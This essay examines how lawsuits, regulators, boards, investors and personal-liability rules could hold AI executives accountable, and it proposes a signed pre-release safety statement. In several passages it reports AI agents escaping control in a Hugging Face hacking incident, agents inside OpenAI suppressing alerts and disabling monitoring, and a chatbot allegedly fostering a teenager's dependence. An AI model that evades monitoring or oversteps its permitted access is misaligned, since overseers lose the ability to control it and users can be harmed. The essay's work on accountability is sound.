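California wants the court to order better monitoring and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 cases as one violation, the two defendants would owe 80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If it counted a misleading statement once for each of a million customers who saw it, they would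 owe $5 billion. California judges have some freedom in how they count violations, so the penalty is very hard to predict.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC polices unfair and deceptive US business practices. On 30 September 2026, it disclosed an industry-wide inquiry that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. According to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), Reuters described the inquiry as the first official US enforcement action over AI agents that escape control. On 14 October, the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of about 50 pages each for documents on incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy.

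The marketing documents may be the most revealing, because investigators can compare advertisements with test results from the same month to see whether a company told customers something its engineers knew was untrue.

On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not identify them. Anthropic published its plans for a share sale the same day and warned investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models. OpenAI said it would work constructively with the agency. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law.

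The inquiry's independence is open to question. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs a Trump administration task force on AI, and he had already told Reuters that the systems were following instructions rather than acting on their own. Anthropic told investors that it expected to remain under disproportionate government scrutiny. Curi thought the demand for testimony appeared to support this, but the demand is weak evidence as long as nobody outside the agency knows who else received one.

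METR's inclusion gives the government a useful source on what the agents did, but it also shows companies that anything they let an evaluator see may later reach an investigator.

### What an injury lawsuit can bring out

People who sue AI companies usually start with little inside information. In its suit against OpenAI and Altman, the Florida Attorney General claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and alleges everything else "upon information and belief". Lawyers use that phrase for allegations they have reason to believe but cannot yet prove, and they use discovery to find out whether those allegations are true.

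Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco that August (*Raine v. OpenAI*). They allege that the chatbot encouraged their son's dependence on it and helped him plan his death. Florida cites his case as an example of the danger to minors.

The Raines brought several claims, and what they must prove about OpenAI's knowledge depends on the claim.

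- For a defective design, they must show that ChatGPT was less safe than ordinary users would expect, or that the design's risks outweighed its benefits. They do not have to show that anyone at OpenAI knew.
- For a failure to warn, they must show that OpenAI knew of the risk, or could have known from the science of the time, and that ordinary users would not have recognised it.
- For negligence, they must show that a reasonably careful company would have acted differently.
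- For punitive damages, they need clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Because OpenAI is a corporation, they must also connect that conduct to an officer, director or senior manager.

The family must also persuade a jury that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in Adam's death. OpenAI disputes this. In its November 2025 answer, the company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had thought about suicide before he used it, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use.

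The requirement for punitive damages gives the family's lawyers a strong reason to find out what executives knew. The most useful records are probably these:

| Record | Question it could answer |
|---|---|
| The complete conversations | Did ChatGPT mostly steer Adam towards help or away from it? |
| Alerts from OpenAI's monitoring software | Did the company's systems recognise the danger, and did a person see the alerts? |
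| Safety tests of GPT-4o, the model he used | Did OpenAI know before release that safeguards weakened in long conversations? |
| Messages about the launch date | Did executives cut testing short to beat a competitor? |
| Drafts of the rules for conversations about suicide | Who changed the rules, and did anyone object? |

The family alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. If so, OpenAI could detect the danger, but its employees may not have known about it, because software can flag a message that nobody reads. The family also alleges that OpenAI loosened its rules on conversations about self-harm in the year before his death. Anyone can check how the rules changed by comparing the published versions, but finding out why OpenAI changed them would require its internal records.

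Other plaintiffs accuse Altman personally. In a suit on behalf of a user named Allan Brooks, Tech Justice Law (2025) alleges that Altman knowingly sped up GPT-4o's launch in 2024 while "deliberately bypassing critical safety protocols". No court has decided whether this is true. The allegation is also tactically useful. California courts often protect top executives from questioning before trial unless they have personal knowledge that their subordinates lack, so lawyers who can tie Altman to the decision have a better chance of questioning him.

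### Settlements and sealed records

Discovery gives documents to the other side's lawyers, not to the public. The parties usually agree to keep what they exchange confidential, and most of it is never filed with the court. California judges may seal filed evidence only for a strong reason and must seal no more than necessary, but this rule does not apply to documents that were never filed.

If a case settles early, the public may learn almost nothing. In January 2026, Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle suits by several families, including Megan Garcia's, whose 14-year-old son had killed himself. The companies did not disclose the terms. A settlement can be the right choice for a grieving family, who would otherwise face years of litigation and hostile questions about their child, but it also means that no executive has to testify at a trial. Myrow similarly warns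 that California's suit may reveal a great deal unless the two sides settle first.

Sealing can also favour one side's account, as it did with the Tumbler Ridge chat logs. In Adam Raine's case, OpenAI filed his conversations under seal, citing their sensitivity, but said publicly how often ChatGPT had told him to seek help. The privacy concern is real, and his parents had already published excerpts they had chosen.

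### Speed, cost and reach

Discovery is the most powerful of these methods and usually among the slowest. Altman's former colleagues gave evidence in the Musk trial about two and a half years after the board dismissed him. In New Mexico, two years passed between a Meta official's objection to romantic chatbot characters and the release of the messages that recorded it. A company can replace a model several times in that period, so the evidence often comes too late to protect the model's users, but it can still show whether an executive told the truth. Myrow notes that FTC investigations can also take years.

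Discovery is also expensive. WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents about Altman's dismissal. Reading that many at two minutes each would take 1,000 hours and cost $300,000 at $300 an hour. Few families could pay this, so they depend on lawyers who take a share of any award, and those lawyers choose cases that might bring a large award. A user who lost some files to a faulty agent would struggle to find a lawyer.

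State attorneys general can act before anyone has been seriously hurt, and they don't need a large award to justify a case. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on users when California filed, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Another 15 have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack. A preservation demand produces no answers by itself, but if a company deliberately destroys records after receiving one, a jury may assume the records were unfavorable to the company.

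Congress has the widest reach, because it can ask about any subject on which it might legislate, including competitors that nobody has sued.

### Does litigation make executives say less?

The strongest practical objection to lawsuits is that they punish companies for being candid. Bonta's complaint lends this some support, because it cites OpenAI's own admission about the 80 cases and its October report that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Executives at a competitor could reasonably conclude that OpenAI would be in less trouble if it had published less.

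Suppose an incident would cost a company $50 million in lawsuits if it became known, and outsiders have a 30% chance of discovering it without the company's help. Disclosure would cost the full $50 million, while silence would cost $15 million on average (0.3 × $50 million). To make silence equally expensive, a court would have to add a concealment penalty of about $117 million, since 0.3 × (50 + 117) ≈ 50. If the chance of discovery rose to 60%, a penalty of about $33 million would be enough. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is far below either figure.

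Liability can discourage monitoring as well as disclosure. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a claim of "negligent undertaking", which is based on the principle that anyone who takes on a protective task must do it with reasonable care. The principle is sensible for a company that monitors its users for signs of danger, but a cautious lawyer might respond by advising the company to promise less monitoring.

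So far, there is little sign that legal pressure has stopped OpenAI from disclosing incidents. In September 2026, when it was already facing questions from senators, it disclosed its agents' activity on the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. It published its report on disabled monitoring in October, after receiving California's subpoena. OpenAI may have expected journalists or investigators to find these incidents anyway, in which case the pressure made disclosure the less damaging option. It is much harder to observe whether the pressure has changed what its executives write to one another, because a warning that an employee gives by phone leaves no written record for a court to find.

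## Who can sanction or remove an AI executive?

A company's board normally decides whether to remove its chief executive, and whoever chooses the directors can influence that decision. Courts rarely remove chief executives. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* reports that Elon Musk asked for Sam Altman's removal in the lawsuit he lost in May 2026. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the court never ruled on the request.

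| Company | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who chooses the directors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | The board | A trust elects four of the seven; shareholders, led by the founders, elect three |
| Google | The board of its parent, Alphabet | Shareholders; Larry Page and Sergey Brin have roughly half the votes |
| Meta | The board | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes |
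| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Holders of Class B shares, most of which belong to Musk | Shareholders; Musk has about 85% of the votes |

Musk is the hardest AI executive to remove. Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove him as SpaceX's chief executive, chairman or director, according to Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026). At other companies whose founders hold extra votes, the board usually keeps the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows*. Musk's extra votes have no end date, which pension funds and other large investors criticised in the Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026).

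Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta, according to *Elon Musk's Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026). But if every other shareholder voted to replace the directors, he would still win by 60 to 40. Meta's board could legally dismiss him, but he could then replace the board. Sundar Pichai has no such protection at Google, and would probably have to leave if Page and Brin lost confidence in him.

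### Anthropic's founders and trust

Anthropic divides control between its seven co-founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters, and the trust holds another that lets it elect four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The trust can choose directors who might dismiss Dario Amodei, but it cannot dismiss him itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains.

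The trust nominates the director for its fourth seat, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. If the trustees wanted to remove Amodei, they could fill three seats with people who agree. But if the three directors elected by shareholders backed him, the seventh director would have the deciding vote, and the trustees could not replace that director without the committee's consent. The original plan would eventually have let the trust elect three of five directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

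The founders could also act against Amodei. Each of the seven has one vote on how to use their special share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four could use it to replace the three directors whom shareholders elect. At SpaceX, by contrast, such a decision depends on one person. However, Anthropic's founders include Amodei's sister, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that the group has stayed united since starting the company. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

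The group's control can end if fewer than three founders remain in it for 90 consecutive days. That begins a 450-day transition, after which the special share lapses, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

Altman has no controlling stake in OpenAI. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, a condition OpenAI accepted in October 2025 so that the attorneys general of California and Delaware would not oppose its restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the main terms:

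- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and ignore shareholders' profits.
- The foundation's safety committee can order precautions, including halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors.
- The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to change the company's mission, transfer control of it or give up the right to appoint its directors.

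Delaware News (2025) reported that Delaware's attorney general secured similar commitments. Neither set of terms lets an attorney general dismiss Altman, though California can ask a San Francisco court to settle disputes over its agreement.

The foundation's power over the company is weaker in practice, because most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. If they removed the company's directors for failing to control Altman, they would mostly be removing themselves.

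The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, calls this encouraging but found no public evidence that the foundation has staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee's part-time directors can only halt what they hear about, and the campaign could not establish whether anyone had told them, before the Hugging Face break-in, about the agents' earlier escapes.

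### When a board cannot use its power

OpenAI's board had full legal authority to dismiss Altman in 2023, but it reinstated him within days. Suppose the directors of Hale's company dismiss her for approving an unsafe agent, and nine in ten engineers promise to follow her to a competitor. If the directors hold firm, the same people may build the same agent there, under a board that doesn't object. If they give in, Hale returns in a stronger position than before. Either way, a board that cares only about safety could reasonably regret dismissing her.

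Staff may back a chief executive out of loyalty, and their shares also give them a financial reason. In November 2023, OpenAI employees were expecting to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Sam Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. Investors have the same reason to back the chief executive, and a large investor can offer jobs to the whole staff, as Microsoft did.

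The legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter think this is a general problem with giving guardians of a mission power over investors. Their main precedent, according to Gioino (2026) in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors decided to end sales through the company's Israeli licensee, but Unilever overrode them the next year by giving the licensee permanent rights.

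Fried prefers Anthropic's arrangement because, when he wrote, a supermajority of investors could abolish the trust. He expects trustees who can be overruled to press for modest changes and back off before a fight. That may keep investors from abolishing the trust, but it also suggests that the trustees would be least able to act when safety measures were most expensive.

A precedent from an ice-cream company and Sam Altman's brief removal from OpenAI are limited evidence, and neither shows that every dismissal would fail. OpenAI's directors gave staff no example of what Altman had done wrong and had no permanent successor ready. A board with documented findings might keep more of its engineers. Boards can also take smaller steps, such as cutting pay, appointing an independent chair or delaying one product, which give employees less reason to leave.

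Employees can also threaten an executive whom nobody can dismiss. Musk can outvote every other shareholder, but he cannot make xAI's researchers stay.

### What investors can do

Investors who lose money because an executive misled them can sue under Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud. It covers private share sales as well as public ones, so it already applies when OpenAI's investors and employees trade its shares. An investor must generally prove that a statement was false or misleading, that it was important to investors (materiality), that the speaker knew it was misleading or was reckless about whether it was, that the investor relied on it, and that it caused the loss.

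Silence alone is usually lawful. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a pure omission does not violate SEC Rule 10b-5(b), which covers misleading statements, but an omission can if it makes something the company did say misleading. The rule is therefore more useful for punishing false statements and selective disclosure than for forcing a silent executive to disclose information.

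The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can also sue executives and ask a judge to bar them from running any public company. In 2018 it accused Musk of misleading investors by tweeting that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private. He settled without admitting wrongdoing, paid $20 million and gave up the chairmanship for three years, but remained chief executive. A jury later cleared him in a separate lawsuit by shareholders over the same tweets.

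A stock market listing adds disclosure duties. A listed company must publish audited accounts and report certain events within four business days, including cybersecurity incidents important to investors. It must also disclose transactions above $120,000 in which an executive has a material interest. If OpenAI listed, this rule would cover many of the dealings with Altman's other companies that the old board says it struggled to learn about.

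Buyers of newly listed shares can also sue under Section 11 of the Securities Act if the document registering the shares contains an important falsehood, and they don't have to prove that anyone intended to deceive. Directors, and the executives who signed the document, can be personally liable unless they investigated with reasonable care. But buyers must trace their shares to that document, and the Council of Institutional Investors explains that this becomes practically impossible once insiders' older shares mix with the new ones.

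SpaceX listed in June 2026 and Anthropic on 19 November. OpenAI remains private, but Not For Private Gain cites reports that the company plans to list in 2027 or sooner. Anthropic's non-founder employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day of trading, so people who bought its shares on the open market may already find it difficult to trace them to the offering.

SpaceX's shareholders have less access to the courts. SpaceX's prospectus, the *S-1/A*, states that the company's rules bar class actions and jury trials in disputes with shareholders. To hold a director or officer liable for a breach of duty, shareholders must prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing breach of law or an act beyond the company's powers. SpaceX concedes that courts may refuse to enforce some of its restrictions on lawsuits. To put most proposals to a vote, shareholders must hold 3% of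 the voting shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price.

Prospectuses can protect executives by warning about almost everything. Anthropic's has about 94 pages of risks, including that its models may act in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". An investor who read that can hardly claim surprise if it happens. But a company may mislead investors if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2018, Google found a flaw that had exposed data from its social network, Google+, and Alphabet then told investors twice that its risks had not materially changed. Google said it found no sign that anyone had misused the data. An appeals court let investors sue, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

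### Harm that investors can ignore

A false statement can harm many people without being important to investors. Suppose Hale's company is worth $100 billion, and she announces that its agent has never deleted a file when it has actually destroyed the files of 10,000 customers, who lost $2,000 each. They lost $20 million in total, or 0.02% of the company's value. If the company repaid all of it, somebody with $10,000 in shares would lose about $2, so a court might decide that no reasonable investor would care about the false statement.

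The law sets no fixed percentage below which a fact stops mattering, and Hale's lie might make investors doubt her other statements. But the law would still protect people who bought shares, and any damages would go to them instead of the people whose files disappeared.

The gap between the public's losses and shareholders' losses is wider for disasters. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the public's average loss is $10 billion. Shareholders of a company worth $100 billion can lose no more than that, so their average loss is at most $100 million. They may accept that risk for a profitable product.

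Some investors have tried to make companies act on safety. Shareholder activists pressed Meta over children's safety for years at its annual meetings, but Meta resisted and Zuckerberg had the votes to defeat them. The activists were right that the issue would become expensive. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, The Straits Times reports.

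### Four models of personal liability

Most penalties for misleading the public fall on the company, and shareholders end up paying them. The law can hold an executive personally responsible in at least four ways.

| Model | What the accuser must prove | Who can act | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware's oversight duty | In bad faith, a director or officer set up no system for reporting serious problems, or ignored clear warnings | Shareholders, on the company's behalf | Damages, paid to the company |
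| Responsible corporate officer doctrine | The company broke a law that the doctrine covers, and the officer had the authority to prevent or correct it but failed to | Federal prosecutors | A fine or, for a first food or drug offence, up to a year in prison |
| Sarbanes-Oxley certification | An executive signed a financial report knowing that it did not meet the legal requirements | Federal prosecutors; the SEC in civil cases | Up to $5 million and 20 years in prison if wilful |
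| Britain's Senior Managers Regime | A financial firm broke a rule, and the manager responsible for that area did not take reasonable steps to prevent it | Financial regulators | A fine or a ban from the industry |

Delaware's duty of oversight dates from the *Caremark* case of 1996, in which the judge said claims based on it were possibly the hardest in company law to win. They became somewhat easier in 2019, when a court let shareholders proceed with a claim against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, whose contaminated ice cream had killed three people. The directors had no regular process for discussing food safety. Boeing's directors settled a similar case over two fatal crashes for $237.5 million. In 2023 a judge held that officers have the duty too, and in 2025 Zuckerberg and other current and former Meta leaders settled claims about users' privacy for $190 million.

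These cases have probably led some boards to discuss safety regularly and keep minutes. They are less useful against an executive who considered a warning and made a bad choice, because bad judgement is not bad faith. OpenAI's executives told two employees worried about monitoring that tests had to move quickly. A shareholder could call that ignoring a clear warning, but the executives could answer that they had weighed it.

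The responsible corporate officer doctrine is much stricter. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, over a rat infestation in one of its warehouses. He had delegated the cleaning, but inspectors had already warned him about another warehouse, so he knew delegation was not working. Prosecutors did not have to prove he intended any harm. An officer can defend himself by showing he was powerless to prevent the violation.

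Park paid a fine of $250. More recently, two executives of an egg company received three-month prison sentences after the company's eggs gave people salmonella, although prosecutors accepted that neither had known about the contamination. Such cases are rare, and researchers have no good measure of whether the doctrine has made food safer. The doctrine also requires an underlying offence, so an AI version would depend on legislators first making particular safety failures criminal.

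Certification under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is the closest model for disclosure. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must sign each periodic financial report. They certify that they have read it and that, to their knowledge, it contains no important falsehood or misleading omission. They also certify that they have evaluated the company's controls and told the auditors about serious weaknesses and any fraud by people who run those controls. This makes it harder for them to claim later that nobody asked them about these matters.

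Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies manipulated their accounts less but more often changed their operations to reach profit targets, for example by cutting research. The study cannot separate the effect of making executives certify accounts from that of the act's other reforms. Convictions for false certification are rare. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried under the certification provision, was acquitted in 2005 even though several of his finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud.

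Britain adopted the Senior Managers Regime for banks in 2016 because regulators had struggled to hold individuals responsible for the financial crisis. Regulators approve senior managers before they start, and each manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. In a 2020 review by the Bank of England's regulatory arm, the great majority of firms said the regime had improved behaviour, though firms have an incentive to tell their regulator this.

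In a 2019 letter, Barclays told Britain's Financial Conduct Authority that its chief executive, Jes Staley, did not have a close relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The authority found that Staley had recklessly approved the misleading letter and banned him from senior posts in finance. He denied misleading anyone, but a tribunal upheld the ban in 2025. No American regulator could similarly ban the head of an AI company for a false statement about safety, unless the statement also misled investors.

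### What a signed safety statement could contain

An AI chief executive could sign a similar certificate before each major release. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that any answer about control should contain a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that somebody has used or tested. A statement meeting that standard, with the Sarbanes-Oxley wording on knowledge, might read:

1. I decided on [date] to release [model]. I had the authority to stop it.
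2. I have read the results of every safety test in the attached list, including the failures. The list is complete, and gives the number of days that testers had.
3. At the expected level of use, we estimate [number] serious failures a month. The estimate could be wrong by [range].
4. The attached record lists every incident during development in which the model got past a restriction.
5. [Number] employees or outside evaluators objected to the release. The record contains each objection and my written reply, without the objectors' names.
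6. We last tested our procedure for withdrawing the model on [date]. It took [time].
7. My financial interests in this release are [list].
8. I asked the people named in the record whether anything important was missing. To my knowledge, this statement contains no important falsehood or misleading omission. If I learn otherwise, I will correct it within 72 hours.

For example, Hale decided to sell the file-tidying agent, which wrongly deleted files in three of a hundred tests. At 100,000 tasks a day, she would have to predict about 3,000 wrongful deletions daily. With only a hundred tests, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.6% and 8.5%, or about 600 to 8,500 deletions a day. Signing a statement with those figures is much harder than signing a promise that the company takes reliability seriously, and a board that read it would know what to ask.

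If Hale hid the three failures, the second item would be false, and the test records would prove it. It would also be false if she never read the results. If she read them, disclosed them and still thought the agent fit to sell, the statement would protect her from a charge of dishonesty, and any dispute would be about her judgement. An engineer who had objected could check whether the record included the objection.

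The third item would be difficult for more dangerous models, because nobody can estimate the chance of a rare catastrophe from a few hundred tests. An honest executive would have to write that the company does not know. That answer might alarm the public, but it would inform them better than a reassuring, unsupported number.

OpenAI's Astra model shows how the statement might work in practice. By September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had designated Astra as having critical cyber capabilities. At that time, OpenAI's published safety framework, last revised in April 2025, set out no safeguards for that level, though the company had said in August that it would adopt new safeguards and update the framework. If Altman had been asked to sign the statement before release, he would have had to list the tests of those safeguards and the agents' escapes during development. The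 form above would not have required him to say whether the framework was up to date, so it needs a ninth item that identifies the written safety standard the company applied and any part of it that was missing or that the company did not follow.

### Objections to naming one person

Critics can object that a signature makes one person the scapegoat for a failure that hundreds of people caused. A British case gives this some support. After a botched computer migration locked customers of the bank TSB out of their accounts in 2018, regulators fined the bank £48.65 million, and the only individual they fined was its chief information officer, Carlos Abarca. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that the record should preserve the whole chain of evidence and challenge, and that the name is there so a committee can't obscure who was responsible for a decision. They also want the named person to be senior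 enough for the name to mean something. Requiring the chief executive's signature meets the objection better than letting the company nominate someone, because a chief executive is hard to present as a minor figure who took the blame.

The second worry is that lawyers will draft every word and executives will learn to say less. This is likely wherever the statement allows vague answers. Sarbanes-Oxley certificates use almost identical wording at every company, so readers learn little from the text. Most of the proposed statement requires dates, counts and attached records, which are harder to make vague. The statement could still discourage staff from putting warnings in writing. Letting objectors file directly with the safety committee or an outside supervisor would reduce that risk but not remove it.

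The most serious objection to sanctions is that they encourage excessive caution. An executive who faces punishment for a harmful release, but not for withholding a useful one, has a reason to delay every release. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. They would judge the decision instead of the outcome, asking whether the executive disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warnings in writing and left the critics alone. Under that test, Hale would not be punished for releasing a well-tested agent that later failed in a way nobody had foreseen.

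Decisions are hard to judge fairly after a disaster, because a risk that came true looks more obvious than it was. A written record made beforehand helps reviewers see what the executive knew at the time. Prison for an honest misjudgement, as *Park* would allow, might well keep useful products off the market and capable people out of the job. A careful executive has much less to fear from a ban or a fine for signing something they know is false, because they can avoid it by telling the truth, without necessarily delaying the release.
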